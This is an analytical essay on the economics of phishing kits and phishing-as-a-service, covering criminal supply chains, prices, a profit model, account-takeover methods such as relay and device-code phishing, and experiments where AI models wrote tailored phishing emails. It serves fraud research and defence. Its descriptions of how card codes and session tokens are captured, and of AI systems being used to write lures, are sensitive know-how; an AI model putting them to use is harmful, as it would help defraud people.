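# How generative AI changes the economics of phishing kits and templated fraud

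## What is templated fraud, and how does it make money?

In phishing, a criminal poses as a bank, a delivery company or an office email system and persuades people to hand over passwords, card numbers or access to an account. Much of it is templated fraud, in which the criminal reuses the same messages, pages and scripts on many victims. The lure is the message that brings a victim in, such as a text about an unpaid road toll. The page it links to often comes from a phishing kit, a package of files that reproduces a trusted site's pages and sends the criminal what victims enter.

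A developer writes a phishing kit and sells or rents it to operators, who use it to defraud people. Some developers rent their kits by subscription and include hosting, updates and support. The trade calls this phishing-as-a-service, or a phishing service for short.

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images and code and produces new material of the same kind on request. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can draft and translate messages, write the code for a web page and hold a conversation. The phishing trade had templates and specialists long before these systems existed. In *There is No Free Phish*, Cova, Kruegel and Vigna examined 503 kits gathered over two months in 2008 and described a business that was already largely automated, with well-defined roles. More than a third of the free kits secretly sent the stolen data to a second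 address, probably that of the developer, who could then use the data while the operator found the hosting and the victims.

### One campaign from start to finish

Google described much of the business behind the road-toll text campaign in a lawsuit in November 2025. The 25 unnamed defendants are allegedly linked to the sale of Lighthouse, a China-based phishing service that Google says has harmed more than a million people in 120 countries (Krebs on Security, 2025).

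An operator starts by getting a kit. Customers of one kit, Lighthouse, can buy licences ranging from weekly to permanent, according to Google's complaint as quoted in *Scam USPS and E-Z Pass Texts and Websites* (Schneier, 2025). A licence gives them a choice of more than 600 page templates, which imitate over 400 organisations.

Phishing kits have much in common. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. A typical kit contained page templates, a channel for sending the stolen data to the operator, and a filter that hides the page from security companies' scanners. Much of the code was the same from kit to kit. The list of blocked internet addresses was nearly identical in 126 kits, and 284 had no means of hiding. However, researchers can only study the kits they find, and the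 better-hidden ones may well be more sophisticated.

The pages then need many web addresses, because defenders keep taking phishing pages and domains offline. Lighthouse belongs to a cluster of services that researchers call the Smishing Triad, after "smishing", or phishing by text message. The security firm Silent Push found that about 25,000 of the cluster's domains were active in any eight-day period.

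The fraudster next needs a contact list and a way to send messages. Google alleges that a "data broker group" supplies the list of targets and a separate "spammer group" supplies the tools for texting them in bulk. Other services leave this to the customer. Microsoft found that Tycoon 2FA, a service for breaking into email accounts, came with pages and hosting but no way to send email.

The toll messages mostly bypass the phone networks. In an earlier investigation, Krebs on Security (February 2025) described racks of phones sending them through Apple's iMessage and Google's equivalent, from accounts the criminals had created in bulk. Criminals can send much larger bursts by email. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.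 The campaign reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours.

A victim who follows the toll link sees a small bill and types in a card number. The page captures each field as it is filled in, so the criminals get what the victim typed even if the victim never presses "submit". They then try to add the card to an Apple or Google mobile wallet on their own phone. The bank texts the victim a one-time code, and the page asks for that code as if it were needed to approve the toll. If the victim types it in, the criminals have a working copy of the card.

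This step takes labour because the codes expire within minutes, so somebody has to be there when one arrives. Ford Merrill, a researcher at the security firm SecAlliance who has followed these groups for years, thinks this is why they seem to send only a few dozen messages at a time.

The last stage is cash-out, turning stolen accounts, card details or payments into money the criminal can keep. The groups load several victims' wallets onto one phone and wait seven to ten days. Then they sell the phone to another criminal or run charges through sham online shops, often for $100 to $500 in total. The lure is the easiest part to change. By December 2025, texts offering T-Mobile customers reward points led to the same sequence, including the one-time code (Krebs on Security, 2025).

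### Three ways into an account

The toll campaign steals payment card details. Many others try to gain access to accounts, such as email, in one of three ways, and different defences stop each one. The most familiar defence is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to the password, such as a code from a text message or a tap on a phone prompt.

The oldest method is password theft. The fake page records a username and password, and the operator later uses them to sign in. Multi-factor authentication stops an operator who has only the password, so many kits also ask for the verification code. Ousat and colleagues queried the Telegram accounts that received stolen data from some of the kits they studied, and retrieved messages that included 509 pairs of usernames and passwords and 425 texted verification codes. These codes soon expire, so the operator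 has to use them quickly.

Relay phishing, also called adversary-in-the-middle phishing, removes the time pressure. The fake page sits between the victim and the real site and passes information between them in real time. It forwards the victim's password, then shows the real site's request for a second proof of identity and forwards the victim's response. The real site then issues a session token, which is data showing that a user has already signed in, and the relay keeps it. Anyone with the token can get into the account, even after a password change, unless someone also cancels the open session. Tycoon 2FA worked this way, and according to Microsoft it got past nearly all the common kinds of multi-factor authentication, including texted codes and phone prompts.

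Device code phishing abuses a sign-in feature meant for devices on which typing a password is awkward, such as televisions and printers. The device shows a short code, and its owner enters the code on the real site from a phone or laptop to give the device access. In the fraud, the code belongs to the attacker's device. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026), a public warning about one service that offers this kind of phishing, describes how a lure gives the victim a code and directions to Microsoft's genuine page. Entering the code there authorises the attacker's device. The attacker needs no fake sign-in page, never sees a password and faces no further checks. EvilTokens, which Microsoft has linked to a widespread campaign, is another such service.

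Multi-factor authentication methods vary greatly in strength. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes them by whether they protect people "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in. Any code that a person types fails this test, because nothing ties the code to the session it was meant for and an impostor can relay it. Passkeys and hardware security keys pass because they hold a cryptographic secret tied to the real site's name, so on a lookalike site they produce nothing that the attacker can use.

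A security key defeats password theft and relay phishing, at least for accounts that offer no weaker way in. It does not defeat device code phishing because, as mjg59 points out in *Making unphishable 2FA phishable*, the victim is on the legitimate site, so the key works normally and the attacker still gets in. Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, in the internet standards document *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, attribute the weakness to the fact that neither of the two devices can verify the other, which by default leaves the user's judgement as the only safeguard.

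### The profit equation

All these campaigns make or lose money in the same way, and one line of arithmetic covers it:

profit = N × d × c × m × v − (F + N × k + R × h)

The first half of the formula is revenue, and the part in brackets is costs. The values below are invented round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of any real campaign.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
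| N | messages sent | 100,000 |
| d | share delivered | 40% |
| c | share of recipients who give up something usable | 0.2% |
| m | share of those thefts turned into money | 25% |
| v | average taking from each theft turned into money | $250 |
| F | fixed cost, such as the kit and its hosting | $1,000 |
| k | cost per message | $0.01 |
| R | replies handled | 200 |
| h | labour cost per reply | $5 |

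Of 100,000 messages, 40,000 arrive. Eighty recipients give up something usable, and the operator cashes out 20 of those thefts at $250 each, bringing in $5,000. After $1,000 in fixed costs, $1,000 for sending and $1,000 for labour, the profit is $2,000. Anyone who needs a person's attention counts as a "reply" here, whether they write back with a question or are waiting on a page with a code that is about to expire, so R can be larger than the number of thefts.

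In this example, the average message brings in 5 cents (0.4 × 0.002 × 0.25 × $250). It costs 1 cent to send and, if replies rise in proportion to messages, another cent in labour. The remaining 3 cents go towards the fixed cost, which the operator recovers after about 33,000 messages. After that, the 3 cents are profit, as long as the shares don't fall.

Real values are hard to find, and a well-known estimate shows how much one of them can change the total. Krebs on Security put the fraudulent charges from the Chinese text-message groups at about $15 billion over a year, multiplying nearly 33,000 domains by 1,935 cards per domain and $250 per card. The 1,935 figure is the midpoint of two very different averages. The security firm Resecurity found 108,044 cards across 31 domains, or 3,485 each, while the researcher Grant Smith found 438,669 across 1,133 domains, or 387 each. Pooling the two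 datasets gives about 470 cards per domain, which lowers the total to roughly $3.9 billion.

The estimate also treats m as 100%. The $250 comes from Merrill's range of $100 to $500 for each card that ends up in a mobile wallet, but some of the stolen cards presumably never got that far. A bank's loss also isn't the same as v. A group that sells a phone with five wallets on it for $500 makes $100 per card, before subtracting the price of the phone, however much the buyer then spends.

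Generative AI could change four of the terms. It could lower F if it makes kits and pages cheaper to build, and k if part of the cost of a message is writing or translating it. It could lower h if software can answer victims in place of paid staff, and raise c if better-written or more personal lures persuade more people. A change in one term can also affect others. Where labour limits how many messages a group sends, as Merrill suspects of the toll campaigns, a lower h would allow a higher N and R.

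Two other terms depend mainly on defenders and banks. The delivered share, d, depends largely on email and messaging companies and their filters. The cashed-out share, m, depends on what a thief can do with the stolen data, and for payment cards the banks decide much of that. The toll campaign works because many banks accept a texted code as proof that a customer wants to add a card to a mobile wallet. Some banks in Europe and Asia make the customer log in to the bank's app first, so a card number and a texted code are not enough.

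## Who does what in the phishing-kit market, and what does each part cost?

Most of the costs in the profit equation are prices that one criminal charges another. An operator pays the fixed cost, F, mainly to a developer and a host, and the cost per message, k, to whoever supplies the contact list and the means of sending. These prices limit what AI can save, so if a kit already sells for $20, software that builds one for free saves the operator only $20.

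*Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) tracked what sellers offered on two hacking forums, one over six years and the other over seven. As the forums grew, the range of goods widened, the trade became more specialised, and sellers came to depend on one another. For instance, someone who rented out attacks that knocked websites offline needed hacked servers from somebody else.

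*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined whether individuals specialise too. The study collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum, and sorted the communities into six stages, from technical tools to money laundering. Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted in only one stage, while the 8.8% that posted in three or more wrote almost half of the content.

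The 71.6% probably overstates how specialised the trade is. Most accounts posted briefly and didn't return, and an account with one post can only be counted in one stage. The overlap between communities is better evidence, because the researchers compared it with the overlap expected by chance, given how many communities each account had joined. The communities for hacking tools, stolen cards and fraud techniques shared many members. Those for forged documents, bank fraud and laundering each had mostly separate members.

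### Who gets paid, and how

A developer can sell a kit outright, rent it out, or give it away and secretly collect a copy of the data its users steal. Copying a kit costs nothing, so every buyer is a potential competitor of the developer who sold it. In *Catching Phishers By Their Bait*, Bijmans, Booij and colleagues (2021) found both creators and resellers offering kits on the messaging app Telegram. People often leaked the sold kits for free afterwards to frustrate the seller. A reseller has no development costs and earns the markup, presumably until the kit leaks. Renting reduces this risk because the customer never holds the code.

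RaccoonO365 sold subscriptions to a phishing service for breaking into Microsoft 365 accounts. According to Microsoft's *Inside the takedown of RaccoonO365*, customers got ready-written lures, copies of Microsoft's sign-in pages and a tool that took up to 9,000 email addresses a day. The sellers also offered discounts, package deals and a help desk. Cloudflare (2025), whose network RaccoonO365 had used to hide its servers, found that the kit relayed sign-ins and so captured session tokens as well as passwords. A 30-day plan cost $355 and a 90-day plan $999, payable only in cryptocurrency. The subscription covered the work of a developer, a host and a message sender, but customers still had to supply a list of addresses and find a way to make money from the accounts.

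Other hosts sell only computing power. RedVDS rented out virtual Windows computers, which ran in a data centre and which customers controlled remotely. When Microsoft (2026) announced legal action against it in January, its cheapest plan was $24 a month, and it ran a loyalty programme with referral bonuses. Microsoft's *RedVDS and the Invisible Infrastructure of Modern Cybercrime* attributes its appeal to the absence of usage logs and to customers' ability to wipe a machine and start afresh within minutes. Customers used the machines to send phishing emails, host scam pages and carry out business email compromise. The fee was flat, so RedVDS's income from a customer did not depend on how much that customer stole.

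List sellers get the names they sell from company data leaks and from fake surveys that promise a prize. In *Scammers Paradise*, researchers at the security firm Guardio posed as a beginner assembling a campaign against customers of one American bank. They haggled the seller of a fake bank page down to $30, while the list of 100,000 customers cost them $200.

Message senders either rent out their tools or work for a share of the takings. *W3LL Done*, van den Berk's 2023 presentation on a shop for phishing supplies, lists one email-sending tool at $65 to $90 a month and another at $100 to $180. People known in the trade as "traffic providers" bring visitors to a phishing page, and callers keep up the deception by talking to victims who have clicked. *Illicit Enterprise* (Taisiia G., 2026) reports that recruits of this kind get a cut of the profits, a monthly retainer or a fixed fee per task,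 and that job adverts often ask for a deposit.

An operator who pays these people in advance keeps whatever money is left. Many operators sell the stolen data instead of taking money from victims themselves. Kaspersky found that criminals seldom use phished data immediately and more often sell it in bulk to data brokers. Guardio saw social media logins selling for as little as a dollar, and bank accounts and cards for up to hundreds of dollars.

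In its sample calculation, Guardio assumed that a login for a bank account holding at least $10,000 would sell for about $200, or at most 2% of the balance. If that is roughly right, the low price suggests that cashing out is hard, since the buyer still has to move the money before the bank blocks the account or reverses the transfer.

Cash-out specialists are the buyers in this trade. Flashpoint's *The Phishing-as-a-Service Pipeline* (2026) describes one, known as "JUN JUN", who bought phished logins, picked out the high-value accounts, and laundered the proceeds through tax fraud and credit card repayments. One person can fill several roles. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) examined a dozen Chinese-language phishing services and found that their developers typically also sell laundering, personal data, domain names, servers and help with sending messages. Some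 also trade in stolen cards. Neither report gives a fee for cash-out work.

### What the parts cost

| Who gets paid | For what | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Basic kit | from $10 | April 2026 | Flashpoint |
| Developer | Page that gets past a second proof of identity | $100 to over $800 | undated | Guardio |
| Developer | Rented kit imitating several Dutch banks | €75 a week | about 2020 | Bijmans and colleagues |
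| Phishing service | RaccoonO365 subscription | $355 for 30 days, $999 for 90 | September 2025 | Cloudflare |
| Host | RedVDS virtual computer | from $24 a month | January 2026 | Microsoft |
| List seller | 100,000 customers of one bank | $200 | undated | Guardio |
| Message sender | Email-sending tools | $65 to $180 a month | 2023 | van den Berk |
| Operator | Stolen social media login | from $1 | undated | Guardio |
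| Operator | Stolen bank account or card | up to hundreds of dollars | undated | Guardio |

These are mostly asking prices, and Guardio's $30 page shows that sellers negotiate.

The price of a phishing page depends mainly on what it does besides imitating a real site. A copy of a login screen starts at $10. A page that also connects to the real site and gets past two-factor authentication costs ten to eighty times as much. A tool that only makes it easier to imitate a website therefore competes with the cheapest kind of page.

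Sending email is also cheaper than the invented 1 cent per message in the profit equation. A RaccoonO365 customer who used the full allowance could email 270,000 addresses in 30 days for $355, or 0.13 cents each, including the pages and hosting. Guardio's contact list adds 0.2 cents per name, and the operator can reuse it. Fraud by text message takes more resources, because the toll gangs need phones, accounts and people to watch for one-time codes.

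There is little sign that prices have fallen overall. Trend Micro's *Bridging Divides, Transcending Borders* found that prices on English-language criminal forums had stayed similar to 2015 levels, though this finding covers many goods besides phishing kits.

### What advertisements can and cannot show

The security firm Intel 471 analysed 197 phishing-related offers from several underground forums and marketplaces for its *2026 Phishing Outlook*, one of two recent attempts to describe this market by counting posts. The offers came from 170 different account names, most with only one or two listings. Recruitment was the largest category at 31%. Traffic providers made up 57.4% of the recruitment offers, developers 11.5% and callers 9.8%.

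Those percentages come from only about 61 recruitment offers, of which 35 were for traffic providers, seven for developers and six for callers. Two or three more posts would noticeably change the share for callers, but the gap between traffic providers and developers is harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that demand on these forums is higher for people who can bring in victims than for people who can write code, which fits the low price of a basic kit.

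The other attempt is much larger and noisier. In *The Phishing Kits Economy in Cybercrime Markets*, a report for the security firm Flare, Morag gathered a year of posts containing terms such as "phishing kits" and removed duplicates, leaving 8,627. Of these, 43.83% mentioned two or more kinds of target, usually banks, online shops and PayPal together. Morag reads this as a sign that kits imitating many brands dominate the market.

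The posts only weakly support that reading. Any text that names both a bank and PayPal counts, including a news article, and Morag classed 21.2% of the collection as news or irrelevant. Another 22% looked like scams or fakes, and about 15% of all posts came from a single Italian news feed. Only 33 posts were clearly adverts from sellers, and 101 came from would-be buyers, one of whom wanted a kit priced at $2,000. The conclusion may well still be right. In 2008 Cova and colleagues found just two kits that imitated more than one organisation, but in 2020 Bijmans and colleagues found that four of the five largest kit families they identified each covered several banks.

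Even a clean set of adverts would be weak evidence of sales, because sellers and buyers agree deals in private messages. A post by a seller who never finds a customer counts the same as a post by the market leader, and one seller may use several names. RaccoonO365 is a rare case with figures for both interest and sales. Its Telegram channel had 845 members in August 2025, but Microsoft estimated that the payments it traced came from only 100 to 200 subscriptions. Some of those were presumably renewals, so the number of customers may have been lower.

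Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argued more generally against this kind of counting in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). Open criminal markets are full of cheats who take payment and deliver nothing, and buyers have no legal recourse. This risk acts as a tax on every deal. People with something valuable avoid the tax by dealing only with partners they trust, which leaves the open forums to newcomers and those who prey on them. On this view, the $200 bank login is cheap partly because the buyer doubts that it works, and adding up the advertised goods greatly overstates how much money the market makes.

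*Unveiling the Underground Phishing Ecosystem* (Kim, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 70,055 phishing-related posts made on 13 forums between 2013 and 2025. That is enough to track what was on offer from year to year, but what people bought is still mostly unknown.

### What the kits' code shows

The kits are better evidence because researchers can take them apart. Cova and colleagues ran each kit on an isolated server, had a program fill in the fake forms, and recorded every address to which the kit tried to send the submitted data. They counted any address that did not appear openly in the code as a backdoor, meaning a hidden way to send the data to someone other than the operator.

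The researchers found backdoors in the free kits on download sites and also in 61 of the 150 kits they took from live phishing sites. Twenty of those 61 sent data to addresses that also appeared in the free kits. The operators had evidently used these kits without noticing the backdoors.

A backdoored kit also sends the stolen logins to somebody else, who may empty or resell the accounts before the operator does. This lowers m, the share of thefts that the operator can turn into money. Backdoors were still a concern seventeen years later, when RaccoonO365 advertised "zero backdoors" to its customers.

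Bijmans and colleagues collected 70 kits aimed at customers of Dutch banks, 46 from Telegram and 24 from phishing sites whose files were publicly visible. They linked two kits if at least 75% of the files in one also appeared in the other. The resulting ten families contained 53 of the kits. The two largest families, with 26 kits between them, used the same control panel, uAdmin. Investigators connected uAdmin with more than half of all phishing attacks in Australia in 2019, and Ukrainian authorities announced the arrest of its developer in February 2021.

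The researchers then used this copying to detect phishing sites. They made a fingerprint for each kit from unusual file names and phrases. A program watched for suspicious new web addresses, visited them and checked for the fingerprints. In four months it found 1,363 phishing domains, or about 19 for every kit in the collection. This method can't measure what share of Dutch phishing used these kits, because it only detects sites that match known fingerprints.

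Ousat and colleagues compared the structure of the code in their 1,300 kits, ignoring what the pages looked like. In 276 of them (21%), the structure was identical to another kit's. The largest cluster had 17 closely related kits, which all imitated banks and used the same code to email the stolen data. They differed in small ways, such as the messages shown to victims, a few extra pages and the address that received the data.

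The kits' lists of blocked visitors also show signs of copying. More kits blocked Tri-County Communications Cooperative than any other organisation, including Google and Microsoft, and just two of its internet addresses appear in 440 kits. Somebody probably added the two addresses once and later developers copied the list, since it is unlikely that 440 developers each had a reason to block them.

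Reuse makes kits cheap because a developer writes the visitor filter, the control panel and the code for sending data once, and each further customer costs almost nothing to supply. Reuse also lets a defender who has studied one copy recognise the others. For example, the owners of RedVDS set up its computers by repeatedly cloning a single Windows installation with a pirated trial licence. Every clone had the same computer ID, and Microsoft's analysts noticed thousands of attacks apparently coming from one machine.

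Small changes to a phishing page can keep software that compares pages by appearance from recognizing related kits. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that one Chinese-language service now uses AI to make each of its pages unique, which makes known patterns less useful for detecting it. The code behind a new page may still be reused, though, and structural comparisons like Ousat and colleagues' examine that code. Copying across the trade could be less common than they found, since their collection may be missing the best-hidden kits.

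### Does easy entry keep phishers poor?

Herley and Florêncio argued in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008) that cheap kits lead to low earnings, contrary to the common assumption that they mean easy money. The paper compares phishing to fishing in waters that nobody owns. Only so many people will fall for a lure, and a thief can take only so much money from their accounts. Each new phisher takes part of the catch from the others and makes victims and banks more wary. Newcomers keep arriving as long as phishing pays better than their alternatives, so the average income falls to what they could earn elsewhere.

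A simple version of the model used for fisheries makes the logic exact. Suppose there are P operators, and each one's monthly takings fall as the number grows:

takings per operator = a − b × P

Here a is what a lone operator would take, and b is how much each further operator costs all the others. Every operator also spends t on tools and could earn w in some other occupation. People stop joining when

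a − b × P = t + w

What an operator keeps after paying for tools is then w, whatever the tools cost.

In an invented example, a is $5,000, b is $2, t is $500 and w is $1,000. Entry stops at 1,750 operators, who each steal $1,500 and keep $1,000 after paying for tools. If the tools drop to $100, the number of operators rises to 1,950. Each now steals $1,100 and still keeps $1,000, because competition from the 200 newcomers cancels the saving. Victims receive more phishing than before, but the total stolen falls from about $2.6 million to $2.1 million because the market was already overcrowded. In a less crowded market, the total would rise.

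So more phishing does not by itself show that phishers are getting richer. In the model, if AI only makes tools cheaper, t falls and the number of operators grows. If AI brings new victims within reach, for instance by making lures convincing in more languages, a rises and so does the total stolen. With a at $6,000 and tools at $100, the example has 2,450 operators taking about $2.7 million in total, and each still keeps $1,000.

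The argument depends on operators being interchangeable and free to enter the market, and later evidence supports this best at the bottom of the market. In Guardio's hypothetical campaign, a beginner spends $230 and brings in $2,350, about ten times as much. That assumes 100,000 emails yield 50 usable bank logins, which Guardio calls a worst case but gives no evidence for. With five logins and the same mix of account balances, the beginner would bring in about $235 and barely break even.

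RaccoonO365's customers may not have done much better on average. Microsoft traced at least $100,000 in subscription payments and counted at least 5,000 stolen logins, so customers paid roughly $20 for each known theft. Both figures are minimums, so the true cost per login could be higher or lower. At $20, a login is expensive if it might resell for only a few dollars, and only a customer with a good use for the accounts would come out well ahead.

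Developers get paid before anyone is robbed, but the amounts investigators have found are modest. RaccoonO365 took in its $100,000 over roughly a year, and several people were behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* reports that the FBI took about $100,000 from the payment wallets of Outsider, another service, which had 267 templates for text-message fraud. Outsider's income may have been far higher, because the seized amount excludes any money it had already spent.

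RaccoonO365 probably also took in more than the $100,000 Microsoft traced. At the service's list prices, that sum buys enough subscription time to email about 80 million addresses, yet Microsoft says that hundreds of millions of phishing emails went out through it in a year. Either customers paid at least two or three times what Microsoft traced, or they sent each address several messages. Google's researchers saw people behind Chinese-language services regularly posting photos of their luxurious lives on Telegram. Such photos are good advertising, so they may exaggerate. Even if the wealth is real, it may not come from subscriptions, since many of these developers sell other services and some trade in stolen cards.

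Business email compromise is the clearest exception to the low-income argument. Microsoft connected RedVDS with about $40 million in reported fraud losses in the United States from March 2025 to January 2026. One pharmaceutical company, H2-Pharma, lost more than $7.3 million, or 18% of the total. RedVDS customers have broken into accounts at more than 191,000 organisations worldwide since September 2025, and the great majority of those break-ins cannot have led to losses of that size. Average income is a poor guide to this trade because most attempts earn next to nothing and a few earn millions.

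Herley and Florêncio's argument doesn't rule this out. Competition pushes down the return on things anybody can buy, such as the $24 computer available to every RedVDS customer, but it has much less effect on the return on skills that few people have. The criminals who robbed H2-Pharma had been reading an executive's email when he asked a German supplier whether it could accept a cheaper kind of bank transfer. The supplier said no, and soon afterwards the criminals wrote to him in its name, from an address with one extra letter, saying it could after all. He sent 44 cents as a test, and they confirmed it had arrived. They had an American bank account ready for the millions that followed, and the account had closed by the time the real supplier asked about its money.

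## How much does AI save on writing, web pages and translation?

Generative AI can write a message to one executive about one payment, as the criminals who robbed H2-Pharma did, or the single text that toll gangs send to everybody. It can also build the web page behind the link. How much it saves depends on what the work cost before, and the writing for a mass mailing already cost almost nothing.

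If an operator spends half an hour writing a lure and values the time at $34.55 an hour, the average American wage in early 2024, the writing costs less than 0.02 cents per message over 100,000 messages. Sending them through RaccoonO365 cost about 0.13 cents each, and that service supplied ready-written lures anyway.

AI could still help a mass mailing if its wording persuaded more people, which would raise c, the share of recipients who give up something usable. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a phishing exercise at a German university with 7,741 employees. Some staff received a human-written password-reset message modelled on the university's earlier exercises, and 4.1% of them clicked. Others received a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 3.7% clicked.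 Staff may have recognised the password-reset format, so a fresher human-written email might have done better. The paper also describes a study of 36,699 people by Weinz and colleagues, in which AI-written messages sometimes did better than traditional ones.

Older people are a common target for fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written templates to 108 older volunteers in California. Each person got one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. That is about 4.5% of the 268 emails, close to the German rates. The study had no control group, so it shows that AI can write a lure that some older people click on, but not that it writes a better one than a person would. Clicking also doesn't always lead to losing money. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had nearly lost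 money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

### What a tailored attack cost before AI

Spear phishing, which means writing to one person at a time, takes much more work. Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019), in *Hack for Hire*, found out what it cost by posing as customers of 27 services that offered to break into email accounts. The targets were Gmail accounts of invented people, each with a website and a named friend or colleague whom an attacker could impersonate. Only five services attacked a target, while ten never replied, nine turned the job down and three appeared to be scams.

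A successful break-in cost between $100 and $460. The attackers sent each target about ten emails on average, over one to 25 days. They did surprisingly little tailoring for that money. Most lures reused templates that imitated Google, a bank or a government office. Two of the five services added personal details, such as the name of a colleague, but they usually asked the customer for these. Only one attack used details that the service had looked up itself.

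The customers seem to have been paying mainly to get past the email provider's defences. One service charged $77 to break into an account at the Russian provider Mail.ru and $384 for a Gmail account, though a Gmail lure takes no longer to write. In 2017 it had charged $123 for Gmail. Attackers also doubled their price when they learned that an account had two-factor authentication.

A rough calculation also suggests that writing accounts for little of the fee. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves researching four people and writing to each by hand. They took about 34 minutes per person, more than two-thirds of it on research. Ten emails of that quality would take under six hours, or about $31 at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage in 2023. That wage is a reasonable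 guide because most of the hacking services advertised in Russian. Even fully tailored emails would then account for only about a tenth of a $300 fee, and the reused templates presumably cost far less.

So AI is unlikely to make this kind of break-in much cheaper. It could have a larger effect by making it affordable to send tailored lures to people whom nobody would pay $300 to hack. The number of targets had plenty of room to grow in 2018, when Google could link only 372 targeted accounts to three of the services over seven months. By comparison, Mirian and colleagues cite an estimate that ordinary phishing kits affected more than 12 million people a year.

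### Experiments with tailored lures

In the early experiments, people still wrote more effective phishing emails than AI did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with emails that people had written using established persuasion techniques. Among 112 participants, click rates reached 44% for the AI emails and 79% for the human ones, according to Czybik and colleagues.

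A year later, Heiding and colleagues found that phishing emails written by AI worked as well as those written by people. They recruited 101 people around universities, asked for their affiliation and field, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. For some participants, software searched the web, compiled a profile, then wrote and sent an email without human help. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Each email cost about four cents in fees to AI companies.

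The automated emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts. Adding a person to check and correct the AI's work raised the rate only to 56%. In a control group that got an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. Each group had about 25 people, so 54% means 13 or 14 people, and the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 71%.

Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) gives click rates in real attacks of 54% for AI phishing and "roughly 12%" for traditional phishing, without a sample or a method. These rates match the experiment exactly, so they probably come from the same 101 people and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Elsewhere Microsoft calls AI phishing three times as effective as traditional phishing, rather than the 4.5 times these rates imply. A journal version of the experiment, *Evaluating Large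 Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same participants and click rates, so it isn't a replication.

The human experts wrote one email, an offer of research assistant jobs, and sent it to everyone in their group. AI looked up each recipient but did no better than this template, whose subject suited them all. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the template would probably fail with a larger and more varied audience.

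The email's topic may also explain part of the gap with the control group, whose email was about a research seminar. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on phishing exercises, describes an earlier experiment with 7,225 students in which an email threatening their course registration drew clicks from 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all the emails.

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test. They searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on about half the staff. For 3,310 of these people, AI models wrote a profile and then a tailored email. For another 100, a senior researcher did the same by hand, with a limit of seven minutes per person.

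| Experiment | Email | Recipients | Clicked | Cost of preparing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary phishing template | about 25 | 12% | one template |
| Heiding and colleagues | Expert's template for the group | about 25 | 54% | one template |
| Heiding and colleagues | Tailored by AI | about 25 | 54% | 4 cents each |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% | one template |
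| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% | one template |
| Czybik and colleagues | Tailored by a person | 99 | 24.2% | 7 minutes each |
| Czybik and colleagues | Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% | 3 cents each |

In the German rows, "recipients" means people whose email arrived. The paper gives 10.0% for AI-tailored emails because it divides by the number of emails sent instead.

Tailoring by AI seems to have multiplied clicks by about two and a half, but part of that gap arose because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, who clicked less often. The researchers also sent generic emails to small groups of staff who did have public information, about 100 people per group. In those groups, click rates were 5.6% to 7.6% for the AI-written generic email and 3.3% to 6.1% for the human-written one. Among comparable people, tailoring raised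 the click rate by about half over the generic AI email and doubled it over the human-written one.

The 24.2% for the human-written emails is based on 24 clicks, but even the low end of the plausible range, about 17%, is well above the AI's result. The gap may have narrowed since then. For secrecy and privacy, the researchers used small models that run on a single graphics card, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

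More personal detail did not always help. The tailored emails worked on more than 12% of people with little or moderate public information, but on only 6.3% of those with the most. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase and stray from the concrete facts. People with a large public presence may also be warier.

Two surveys help explain when personal details make phishing emails more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated emails that GPT-4o had written for them at four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only their workplace, and the highest included a colleague's name and a shared project. Each added level raised the convincingness rating by just 2.4 points out of 100, and raised the odds of a participant choosing "open the link" by 28%. Details that matched a person's routine made an email more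 believable, while wrong or vague ones made it look fake. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-generated lures based on social media data more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. That comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of tailoring. Both surveys measured opinions, and people who know they are judging phishing emails may behave differently in a busy inbox.

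None of the experiments with real emails measured theft. Their links led to an explanation or a questionnaire, where nobody could give away a password, so the click rates can't serve as values of c in the profit equation. The German click rates may also be too low for an unprepared workplace, because the university had warned its staff that an exercise was coming. On the other hand, the emails were exempt from the spam filter, although in a separate check the filter flagged only one of 3,949.

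### When is tailoring worth paying for?

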